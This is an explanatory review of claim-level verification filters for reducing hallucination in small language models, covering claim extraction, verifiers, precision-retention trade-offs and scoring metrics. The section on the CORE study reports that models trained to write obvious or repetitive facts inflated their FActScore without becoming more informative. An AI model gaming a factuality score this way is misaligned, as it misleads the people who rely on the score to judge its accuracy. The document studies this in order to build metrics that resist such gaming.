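# Claim-level verification filtering for reducing hallucination in small language models

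## What claim-level filtering is, step by step

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A small language model has up to about 8 billion parameters and can run on one consumer machine. A base model has learned only to continue text, so if someone gives it the opening of an encyclopedia entry, it writes more of the entry. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and answers, so that someone can ask it for a biography and get one.

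Both sorts of model write fluent sentences that are wrong. Researchers call this hallucination, and they use the word both for factual errors, which are false statements about the world, and for statements missing from a given source, such as a document the model had to summarise. Either fault can occur without the other. A summary may add a correct birth date that appears nowhere in the document, and a faithful summary of an outdated article repeats the article's mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, similarly distinguishes between factuality, which requires checking against the most current information, and departures from a model's training data, which require a fixed reference.

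Claim-level filtering works on text the model has already written. The filter splits the text into claims, each a single factual statement that a reader could judge true or false on its own. A verifier (a model or procedure) compares each claim with evidence, and the filter removes text according to the verdicts. Filtering doesn't change the model or add knowledge, so the filtered text is shorter than the original.

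A claim is supported if the chosen evidence backs it, which does not always mean the claim is true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) deliberately tests whether a source that readers trust supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true in some global sense. A filter built this way tests directly for statements missing from the source, but it catches factual errors only as far as the source is correct and complete.

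Researchers checked generated text automatically before they began splitting sentences into separate claims. *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) ran an off-the-shelf fact checker on text from base models of 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, treating each sentence as one claim. The checker matched human annotators on 46% of the sentences they marked as supported and only 6% of those they marked as refuted.

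### One biography, seven claims

Suppose that a small model, asked about an engineer, writes this (the man, the medal and the bridge are invented):

> Anton Verbeek was a Dutch bridge engineer, born in Delft in 1921 to a family of bakers. He won the Kessel Medal in 1964 for the Maasdam bridge, and the award paid for his move to Canada. His story inspires anyone who loves bridges.

The filter splits the text into its three sentences and sets aside any with nothing to check. Here it sets aside the last one, since no evidence could settle it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, contains a working prompt for this step. The prompt defines a claim as a checkable assertion that makes a full point when read alone and for which a reader would expect a source. Background framing, hedges, questions and refusals do not count. Exempting refusals from checking matters because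 a sentence like "I could not find anything about him" is often the most honest one in an answer, yet no encyclopedia would support it.

Next, a model extracts a list of claims from the two remaining sentences. The model may correct errors as it extracts them. If it lists the right year for the medal when the text has the wrong one, the verifier passes the claim and the wrong year stays in the biography. To prevent this, the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires exact copies, however implausible or contradictory, and forbids outside knowledge. The same prompt limits the list to ten claims, or four per sentence if that is fewer. In a filter, such a cap would let any claims beyond the limit through unchecked.

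Each claim has to be readable alone, and rewriting it to make it so is called decontextualisation. "He won the Kessel Medal in 1964" needs a name in place of "he" before it can be used as a search query, and "The award paid for his move to Canada" needs names for both the award and the man. A name may not be enough, because there may be two Anton Verbeeks. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of Ann Jansson. A claim about her needs the words "the Swedish footballer" beside her name, or unrelated evidence can seem to support it. But if the claim also includes her birth date and club, the evidence must confirm those details too, and a failed verdict no longer shows which part failed. In a test with specially written evidence, they estimated that added context could make it harder to locate an error in an average of 6% of claims.

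The verifier then checks each claim against text from a fixed source, such as Wikipedia, or from search engine results for the claim. Suppose the verifier is given one article on Verbeek. The article describes a Dutch bridge engineer, born in Delft in 1921, who received the Kessel Medal in 1967 for the Maasdam bridge and used the prize money to emigrate to Canada. It doesn't mention his parents.

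| Claim | Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Verbeek was Dutch | 1 | supported |
| Anton Verbeek was a bridge engineer | 1 | supported |
| Anton Verbeek was born in Delft in 1921 | 1 | supported |
| Anton Verbeek came from a family of bakers | 1 | not covered |
| Anton Verbeek won the Kessel Medal in 1964 | 2 | contradicted |
| Anton Verbeek won the Kessel Medal for the Maasdam bridge | 2 | supported |
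| The Kessel Medal paid for Anton Verbeek's move to Canada | 2 | supported |

The evidence supports five of the seven claims, so the text's factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is about 71%. A single verdict on the whole paragraph would either reject the supported claims along with the unsupported ones or accept errors such as 1964. Judging each sentence separately barely helps, because both checkable sentences mix supported and unsupported claims. Real output is similar. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, a large model, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

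How finely to split a sentence is less settled than the table suggests. If "Won the Kessel Medal in 1964 for the Maasdam bridge" had been treated as one claim, the wrong year would have caused the filter to reject the bridge too. But splitting too finely can remove context needed to check a claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a population figure for France that is correct only for a given year and without the overseas departments. Without those conditions, the number is hard to check. Their system therefore keeps a core statement, attaches the conditions as separate labelled parts, and marks which part is wrong. But when they tested short claims with the evidence already supplied, checking each claim whole beat every method that split it. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 87.6 for whole claims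 and 83.5 for their system. With a larger model, the gap almost disappeared. Splitting is much more useful for texts that contain many facts than for those that contain one or two.

### What the filter deletes

With the verdicts in hand, the filter still needs a rule for turning them into deletions. It can drop a sentence if any of its claims fails, drop it only if the evidence contradicts a claim, or cut out the failed claims and keep the rest of the sentence. Applied to Verbeek, the rules leave very different texts:

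| Rule | Sentences kept | Claims kept | Factual precision of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the sentence if any claim fails | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | none to measure |
| Drop the sentence only if a claim is contradicted | 2 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 75% |
| Delete the failed claim alone | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 100% |

The middle columns give retention, the share of the original answer that survives filtering. It matters whether retention is counted in sentences or claims, because under the strict rule one sentence survives, about how inspiring Verbeek's story is, but no factual claims do. The filter removes five supported claims along with the two bad ones. Non-empty coverage, the share of prompts whose answer still has at least one claim after filtering, records such losses.

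Dropping only contradicted sentences keeps the information about the bakers but removes the information about the bridge. Precision rises only from 71% to 75%, and three of the seven claims are lost.

Deleting only the failed claim gives the best result in the table, but it is the hardest option to implement. The system has to remove "in 1964" and "to a family of bakers" from their sentences and leave grammatical prose without changing the meaning of what remains. Claims also depend on one another. If the model had made up the medal, deleting it would leave "the award" in the next clause with nothing to refer to. Min and colleagues found this kind of dependence in biographies by ChatGPT and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, where most of the facts their annotators marked as irrelevant depended on an earlier, unsupported one.

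The article doesn't say whether Verbeek's parents ran a bakery. If they did, the strict rule and claim deletion both make a false removal, which means deleting a true claim. If the model made the bakery up, the lenient rule makes a false pass, which means keeping a false claim. The choice of rule depends largely on how often the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, which is very often. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three annotators judged 320 claims from model answers against Google results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. On those verdicts, a filter that removed only contradicted claims would remove nine of the 320, while one that removed every claim not supported would remove 144.

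The number of inconclusive claims that were false is unknown. Song and colleagues rechecked fifteen of them. Reading the full web pages confirmed one, and further searching found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other eleven remained inconclusive.

Systems also define "contradicted" in nearly opposite ways. In *LLMpedia* (2026), the verifier may mark a claim as refuted only when the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with it, and a missing mention always counts as insufficient evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact checker with prompts adapted to small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, treats a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it. Under the lenient rule, the first Verbeek sentence is therefore deleted with *ClaimCheck*'s definition but kept with *LLMpedia*'s. Two filters described as removing only contradicted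 text can thus delete very different amounts, and their results are hard to compare without the verifier's instructions.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The pipeline became known as a way to measure text, in which the last step is to count the verdicts. Min and colleagues defined FActScore as the fraction of a response's facts that are supported, averaged over the prompts that the model agreed to answer. They assumed that whether the source supports a fact is not open to debate, that every fact is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this combination comes reasonably close to meeting those conditions.

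Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of the facts in each biography, freelancers corrected the lists, and other people labelled each fact, at about $4 per biography. The share of facts labelled as supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became less well known, and facts late in a biography were less often supported than early ones.

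To avoid the expense, Min and colleagues automated the procedure. One model splits the text into facts, a retriever fetches Wikipedia passages, and another model judges each fact true or false. With the right variant for each system, the automatic score came within two points of the human one. Among the instruction-tuned or chat-tuned models they tested with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna scored around 40%, MPT-Chat 30% and StableLM 17%. Alpaca 7B wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 7B wrote 46, but their precision does not reflect this difference. A model can also raise its score by writing less, and a filter shortens text in the same way.

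Their comparison of automatic judges shows why a low error in the overall score is weak evidence that a verifier will make a good filter. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. A 7-billion-parameter model, combined with a second test based on word probabilities, made more mistakes on individual facts, but its errors balanced, so its overall score was often closer to the truth. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in an average, but a filter that makes both mistakes leaves false sentences in the biography and removes true ones.

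Jerry Wei and colleagues' 2024 Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) extended the method beyond biographies by replacing the fixed source with Google Search. *HalluLens* describes SAFE as using GPT-3.5-turbo for the language tasks. SAFE added a step that rewrites every claim to remove vague references, such as "he", that a search engine cannot resolve, and another that determines whether the claim is relevant enough to check. The choice of source may matter less than expected. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever, and its counts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

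SAFE also introduced a score that penalises short answers. The version that Song and colleagues adopted is F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where P is factual precision and R is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. They set K to the median number of claims that models produce for a given kind of task. If K is greater than 2, an answer with only two claims scores below 1 even when both are right.

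Song and colleagues built VeriScore because they thought SAFE extracted too many claims. SAFE extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number", along with opinions and personal anecdotes, and counted them against the model when no search result supported them. But SAFE's relevance check also discarded 11% of 211 claims in five texts, and more than half of the discarded claims were relevant.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can work out what "he" or "the award" refers to during extraction, without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. As it should, it extracts more claims from biographies (about two per sentence) than from fiction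 (0.03 per sentence).

### Claimify, VeriFastScore and the price of a check

Selective extraction can also miss claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes Claimify, a method that picks out the checkable part of each sentence, resolves ambiguity, and only then splits the result into claims. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context would not lead most readers to the same reading, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. This happened with 3.2% of sentences using GPT-4o and 5.4% using another large model. A filter needs a rule for whether to keep or delete such sentences, since their claims have not been checked.

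The Claimify paper evaluated extractors on whether the source text entails the claims, whether the claims cover everything checkable, and whether each claim keeps the context it needs. On 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o doing the extraction, nearly all of Claimify's and VeriScore's claims followed from the text, but Claimify captured 87.6% of the checkable pieces of information and VeriScore 56.1%. SAFE matched Claimify's coverage, but did so by extracting most of the uncheckable material too. *JointCQ* (2025) applies much the same criteria as a yes-or-no screen on extracted claims.

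Coverage is the first number to look at in a filter. Information that never becomes a claim never reaches the verifier, so if it is false, it stays in the text unflagged. The 44% that VeriScore misses is tolerable in a benchmark that ranks models, but in a filter it would leave much of the text unchecked.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim has enough context by checking whether adding the missing context changes the verdict or the evidence behind it, instead of the usual check of whether the claim reads well alone. About a fifth of claims failed this test for every method they tried, including Claimify.

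The remaining obstacle is the time and computation that verification requires. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore calls the extractor 14 times, searches 23 times and calls the verifier 23 times, which takes about 100 seconds. A benchmark requires this work once per test answer, but a filter has to repeat it every time the small model replies.

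VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), into a single prompt with the response. A small language model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on VeriScore's output, then writes out the claims and verdicts in one pass. Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 6.6 times, but the average times they list, roughly 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give about 4.5.

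The fast version's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single responses and 0.94 for rankings of models. The two agree less on individual claims: the fast version reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave 18% the opposite verdict and missed 15%. These claim-level figures are the relevant ones for a filter, because it acts on single claims, but they only measure agreement with VeriScore, whose own verdicts can be wrong.

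*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves effort differently, by checking simple sentences whole and splitting only complex ones into parts. A complex sentence fails if the evidence refutes any part and passes if the evidence supports every part. Otherwise, the system searches again for evidence on the unresolved parts. On answers averaging 31 sentences, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, SAFE needed about 125 model calls and 94 searches per answer, VeriScore 45 and 34, and ElementCheck 26 and 21. In a test without the step that sorts simple sentences from complex ones, the extra search raised the share of unsupported sentences that the system caught from 16% to 52%. Supplying more search results on the first attempt did not help.

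## How much accuracy a filter adds and how much text it removes

How much a filter improves a text depends on both the text and the verifier. Let p be the share of claims that are true before filtering, s the share of true claims that the verifier passes, and f the share of false claims that it passes. A perfect verifier has s = 1 and f = 0, while one that passes claims at random has s = f.

Of all the original claims, a share ps is true and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is false and passes. Retention in claims, k, is the sum of the two:

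k = ps + (1 − p)f

Precision after filtering is ps / k. Subtracting the original precision, p, gives the gain:

gain = ps/k − p = p(1 − p)(s − f) / k

A verifier that guesses therefore gains nothing, however much it deletes. Suppose instead that s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and that the verifier checks 100 claims from each of two generators:

| | Weaker generator (p = 0.4) | Stronger generator (p = 0.7) |
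|---|---|---|
| True claims, before and after | 40, 36 | 70, 63 |
| False claims, before and after | 60, 12 | 30, 6 |
| Claims kept | 48% | 69% |
| Precision, before and after | 40%, 75% | 70%, 91% |
| Gain | 35 points | 21 points |

The weaker generator gains more accuracy from the filter, but it loses more than half its claims and still ends up less accurate than the stronger one. This is because the filter multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the same factor for both generators. That factor is s/f, where s is the share of true claims kept and f is the share of false claims kept. Here it is 4.5, so the weaker generator's odds rise from 2 to 3 to 3 to 1 (75%), and the stronger generator's rise from 7 to 3 to 10.5 to 1 (91%). For the weaker generator to reach 91% with s still at 0.9, f would have to fall from 20% to below 6%. For a given generator, precision depends only on the ratio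 s/f, so a verifier with s = 0.45 and f = 0.1 would reach the same precision while keeping half as much text.

With these rates, the gain in accuracy is largest when about 32% of the generator's claims are true. Below that point it shrinks because so many false claims get through. Some small models are well below 32%. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the share of supported facts in biographies at 8.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, 47.5% for Qwen3-8B and 76.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same verifier would keep 26% of Qwen3-0.6B's claims, and 70% of those would still be unsupported.

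A larger share of the filter's deletions are mistakes when the generator is stronger. Seven of the 31 claims it removes from the stronger generator's output are true (23%), compared with four of the 52 it removes from the weaker one's (8%). The verifier works equally well on both, but the stronger generator produces more true claims that the verifier can misjudge.

The evidence source limits s even if the verifier makes no mistakes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reuses *VERISCORE*'s claim checks and found that Wikipedia supports only two fifths of the claims that web results support, while nearly all claims with Wikipedia support also have web support. If web support is the standard of truth, a filter that consults only Wikipedia and deletes everything unsupported would have an s of about 0.4 and an f close to zero, so its output would be very precise but would leave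 out most of the true claims.

### When one bad claim removes the sentence

Many filters delete whole sentences because cutting a claim out of a sentence is hard. If a sentence contains three claims, each true or false independently of the others, and the filter deletes the sentence when any claim fails, the sentence survives with probability k³, where k is the fraction of claims that pass. A surviving sentence is wholly true with probability (ps/k)³, where p is the fraction of claims that are true and s is the fraction of true claims that pass.

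| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences wholly true before filtering | 6% | 34% |
| Sentences that survive | 11% | 33% |
| Survivors that are wholly true | 42% | 76% |

Of the claims in the surviving sentences, 75% and 91% are true, the same as when the filter deleted single claims. If claims are independent, deleting whole sentences therefore doesn't improve claim-level precision. For the weaker generator, it keeps only 11% of the claims instead of 48%. Its only advantage is that nobody has to repair sentences.

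Sentences with more claims are less likely to survive. With four claims per sentence, close to the average that Min and colleagues counted, the survival rate falls to 5% with the weaker generator and 23% with the stronger one. The filter also leaves many answers empty. For an answer of five sentences with three claims each, the chance that no sentence survives is 56% with the weaker generator and 14% with the stronger one.

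Deleting the whole answer removes even more. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) tried this on answers to LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual responses. Refusing doubtful answers outright left only 63% of the original detail, even though 92% of the claims had support before filtering.

Real errors are not independent, though. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed one cause in two large models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often committed to a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it, even though they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked separately.

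Chakrabarti found a similar dependence in small models. In Qwen3-0.6B, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In Qwen3-8B the ratio was 1.71, with roughly 50% of claims unsupported after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. The ratio stayed above 1 when only responses containing both kinds of claim were compared, so hard topics alone do not explain the dependence.

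Suppose three-claim sentences follow the two Qwen3-8B rates, which makes about 63% of claims true overall. The filter then keeps 30% of sentences, and 78% of those are wholly true. If the same share of errors fell independently, it would keep 27%, and 70% of those would be wholly true. Clustering puts the false claims into fewer sentences, so more sentences start out wholly true and the verifier has several chances to catch a bad one. In the extreme case, where every sentence is entirely true or entirely false, the filter keeps 30% of the weaker generator's sentences, and 98% of those are true.

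That result assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If a search returns an article about the wrong person, the verifier may misjudge all three claims together. If every sentence is entirely true or entirely false and the verifier gives all its claims the same verdict, the figures return to 48% kept and 75% true, and the sentence filter no longer benefits from the clustering of the generator's errors.

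Errors also become more common as a text goes on. In Chakrabarti's statistical fit, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate in biographies rises from about 10% at the start to roughly 28% at the end, though the size of the rise is quite uncertain. A filter would therefore cut more from the end of a biography than from the start. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) points out that standard evaluation metrics are built on the assumption that claims are independent, despite this pattern.

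### Moving the threshold

So far s and f have been fixed, but if the verifier gives each claim a score, the user can adjust both by choosing the threshold above which the filter keeps claims. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, which reduces retention. It also raises precision as long as f falls by a larger proportion than s. Plotting precision against retention at every threshold gives a precision–retention curve.

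Many papers draw the same curve with error on the vertical axis and call it a risk–coverage curve. Risk is the error rate among the items kept, and coverage is the share kept. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and by the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. A method with no threshold gives only one point. For example, *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) plots ordinary generation as a dot beside the filters' curves.

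The curve matters because any filter can look accurate if it deletes enough. A fair comparison holds retention equal across filters and compares the errors that remain. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did this with text from Qwen3-14B, which is above the small-model limit. The study scored spans, short stretches of text that each carry one piece of information, and five annotators judged whether 2,000 of them were correct. The table gives the share of wrong spans among those kept.

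| Spans kept | SpanUQ | Token entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 11.8% | 12.9% |

SpanUQ reads the model's internal activations, token entropy measures how unsure the model was of each next word, and SelfCheckGPT compares repeated answers to the same prompt. The table's comparison puts SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage because here it gave every span in an answer the same score, so it could not separate good spans from bad ones within that answer.

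Most of the benefit came from deleting the first fifth of the spans. Out of 100 spans, 18.6 are wrong at the start and 8.4 remain wrong after SpanUQ removes the first 20, so about half of those 20 were errors. Only 18% of the next 20 were errors, and 11% of the 20 after that. By the second round, the filter was removing errors at about the same rate as random deletion from the original text would have.

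Stricter filtering also removes more detail when precision is already high. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, a version with a fixed, stricter threshold had 99.3% precision instead of 98.7%, but retained 86% of the original detail instead of 94%.

Two filters sometimes keep the same share of claims without being adjusted to match. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares a simple threshold with a fuller selection procedure. On the test questions, both kept 95.9% of the critical claims, but the error rate was 4.9% with the simple threshold and 2.6% with the fuller procedure, so the fuller procedure was clearly better there. On the development questions, the simple threshold kept 98.7% and the fuller procedure 96.2%, so part of the difference in error on that set could come from the extra deletions.

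Comparing filters that keep the same share of text may still be unfair if they delete from different places. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) filtered training data and found that a filter based on the model's internal beliefs removed more claims than one based on external documents. Accuracy varied with a claim's position, so the resulting difference in text length could have distorted the results, and the experiments controlled for it.

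Small models can score their own claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a confidence score beside each claim, then dropped claims that scored below a threshold. Raising the threshold increased accuracy and lowered recall without retraining. A penalty set during training determined the curve relating accuracy to recall. They measured accuracy on three benchmarks and recall on a fourth, so each point on the curve combines results from different questions.

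On one of those benchmarks, a random true claim scored above a random false one with probability 0.667, where guessing would give 0.5. Reaching s = 0.9 with f = 0.2 requires a probability of at least 0.72, so no threshold on such scores can achieve it. The worked examples above assume a better verifier than this.

Telling a model to include only facts it is confident about works much less well than removing facts that fall below a confidence threshold. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned model, to include only information it was 90% confident about. The share of biographies with at least 90% of their facts correct fell from 5.5% to 3.8%. Training the model on examples with the least confident facts removed raised that share to 12.6%. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies were entirely correct, compared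 with none of the untrained model's. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) put confidence thresholds into the prompts of two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the results clustered together instead of spreading along a curve.

When a filter removes most of the text, the usual scoring convention can hide how many answers it has emptied, because an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported. If a share N of answers still contains a claim, and a share F of those is fully supported, the overall score is 1 − N + NF. A filter that empties 80% of answers and leaves 90% of the rest fully supported would score 98%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore reports claim support, claim retention, non-empty coverage and full support among the non-empty answers together. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which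 filters to a chosen error rate, also separates empty answers and finds that the loss from filtering varies across models and datasets.

### F1 at K

Comparing whole curves is awkward, so benchmarks often use F1@K, which combines factual precision with recall against a target of K supported claims (Recall@K). *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the score to zero when an answer has no supported claims and averages it over answers. For an answer with n claims, of which S are supported and S is no greater than K, the earlier formula simplifies:

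F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

Deleting claims lowers both S and n. A round of deletions raises the score only if the share of supported claims among those deleted is below half the current F1@K. The choice of K can therefore decide whether a filter seems to help. For a 20-claim answer from the stronger generator, counting true claims as supported, filtering raises the expected score from 0.70 to about 0.75 with K = 20 but lowers it from 0.33 to 0.32 with K = 64. If S is above K, recall stays at 1 until the filter has deleted enough supported claims to bring S below K.

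*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* applied Chain-of-Verification, in which a model questions its own draft and revises it, to the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, precision rose only from 0.600 to 0.605, while Recall@64 fell from 0.522 to 0.326 and F1@64 from 0.548 to 0.383, so measuring only precision would have missed nearly all the damage. Chain-of-Verification revises text rather than only deleting it, but here it behaved like a filter whose s and f are nearly equal.

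K is a target number used to calculate recall because there is usually no list of what the answer should contain. With such a list, recall can be measured directly. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models a set of claims to write up and measured the share that appeared in the text. Without further training for the task, Llama 3.1 8B averaged an F1 of 69.1% when it had to include every claim and add no others.

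### Trivial, repeated and missing claims

F1@K still gives every supported claim equal weight. "He was a person" counts as much as the year of a medal, and a repeated claim may count twice. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as separate supported claims in a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, and counted bare song titles as supported claims in another text.

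Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tested how far obvious or repetitive claims could inflate a score. Mistral 7B's FActScore was 54% for normal biographies, 83% when it was trained to write biographies full of obvious facts, and 78% when it was separately trained to write repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker base model, scored 82% after training to state obvious facts.

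CORE selects which extracted claims to verify. It weights each claim by how surprising it is, using −log P, where P is the estimated probability that the claim holds given only facts that fit anyone in the domain, such as "this is a person". With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.01 for P = 0.99 and 4.6 for P = 0.01. CORE then chooses the claims that give the greatest total weight, without including any two where one implies the other. With this step, normal biographies scored 50%, obvious ones 36% and repetitive ones 22%. The score for GPT-2's obvious biographies fell to under 1%.

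In another test, Jiang and colleagues put errors into normal biographies, which lowered FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. Adding ten uninformative sentences raised the score to 57.0%, above the original, although every error remained. With CORE, the corrupted texts stayed between 41% and 42%, below the originals' 49.6%.

The models in these experiments were trained to exploit the score. A filter is not, but it still favours claims that are easy to support. Suppose an answer has four trivial true claims and six informative ones, three of them true. If the verifier passes every trivial claim and has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on the rest, precision rises from 70% to 92%. However, only 82% of the remaining informative claims are true, and the trivial share of the text has grown from 40% to 55%.

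CORE measures only what an answer contains. To measure what is missing, *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts a list of reference facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. Both ratings are rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, and their weighted sum is the fact's importance. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

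The profession of Anton Verbeek, the invented engineer from the earlier example, might be rated 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, his birth 4 and 4, and the way he paid for his move to Canada 3 and 2. With relevance and salience weighted equally, the importances of these three facts are 2, 1.5 and 0.75. A filter that deletes any one of them leaves ordinary recall at two thirds, but weighted recall is 82% if it deletes how he paid for the move and 53% if it deletes his profession.

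Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, and that they cover a few highly important facts more reliably than the full set. Their figures only partly support the first conclusion. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, including Mistral 7B, with 37.9% recall and 35.5% precision. The reference list also depends on what the search finds.

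Precision, the p in the formulas, also depends on the evidence and procedure used to check the text. Llama 3.1 8B's biographies had a precision of 8% in one test and 76% in Chakrabarti's, although both used the same biography benchmark.

A filter cannot raise recall because it only removes text. Measuring recall before and after filtering shows how much of the missing information the filter deleted and how much the model never wrote. In Jafari and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B's biographies lacked 95% of the reference facts before any filtering.

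## Base and instruction-tuned small models before and after filtering

A filter's benefit depends on how much of the text is true before filtering, so the same filter may affect a base model and its instruction-tuned version differently. A direct test would give both versions the same prompts, run one claim-level filter over the answers, and report the error before and after filtering and the share of sentences kept. A search found no such test on small models, though one may exist. Researchers have measured the error before filtering, mostly with short questions instead of long text, and their results conflict. The gain formula is the only available basis for estimating the filter's effect.

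### Does tuning lower the starting error?

Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, scored 20 open models on 15 tasks and averaged the results into two scores out of 100. The factuality score covers answering questions from memory and judging whether statements are true. The faithfulness score covers tasks with a source or an instruction to follow, such as summarising an article.

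Among models of about 7 billion parameters, four of the six tuned versions beat their base model on faithfulness, and three of the six beat it on factuality. Hong and colleagues conclude that tuned models are more faithful but not consistently more factual. Their conclusion about faithfulness overlooks two exceptions, Vicuna and Zephyr, which scored 0.8 and 2.5 points below their base models.

Tuned models made from the same base model also differ a lot. Three of the six started as Mistral 7B. Factuality fell by 4.7 points in Mistral's own Instruct version, fell by 0.3 in Zephyr and rose by 2.0 in OpenHermes. Going from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters within the Bloom family of base models added 5.6 points, so the choice of tuning recipe can matter about as much as a twelvefold change in size. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) had the same problem comparing ordinary language models with diffusion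 models, which refine a stretch of text over several steps. The diffusion models generally hallucinated more when both kinds were only pre-trained, but the results were mixed after tuning, which the paper attributes partly to differing alignment methods.

Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, used the leaderboard's tasks on a wider range of architectures. Among seven small models of the standard type, built on attention (a mechanism that lets the model look back at every earlier word), tuning raised faithfulness in six and factuality in only two. Three base models appear in both studies, and the effects of tuning don't match:

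| Change after tuning, in points | Faithfulness, Hong and colleagues | Faithfulness, Huang and colleagues | Factuality, Hong and colleagues | Factuality, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.8 | +4.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +4.6 | +4.7 | −4.7 | +4.2 |
| Falcon 7B | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −3.8 |

The two studies may have used different tuned releases of Mistral. But their factuality scores for the base models also differ, by 2 to 8 points, so something other than tuning differs between the studies. With gaps this large, a tuning effect of two or three points on one of these leaderboards means little.

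In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tuned four variants of Llama 3 8B on the same instruction data. In two variants, they replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers with Mamba layers, which compress the earlier text into a running state. In the other two, they reset the same share of attention layers instead. They retrained the altered layers before instruction tuning. Tuning raised faithfulness by more than 4 points in the variants that kept attention and by less than 0.2 in the Mamba variants. It raised factuality by at most 1.6 points in any variant. This experiment is better evidence of how tuning affects factual accuracy than the comparisons between released models, whose makers used different data.

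Even the faithfulness gains may not leave a filter with fewer false claims to remove. Huang and colleagues found that the tuned release of Llama 3 8B scored 26.8 points higher than the base model on following instructions and 1.3 points higher on answering questions from memory, but 1.6 points lower on summarisation. One of the instruction tests checks whether an answer meets a list of detailed requirements, so an answer full of invented facts can pass. The summarisation tests count word sequences shared with a reference summary, so they don't check claims either.

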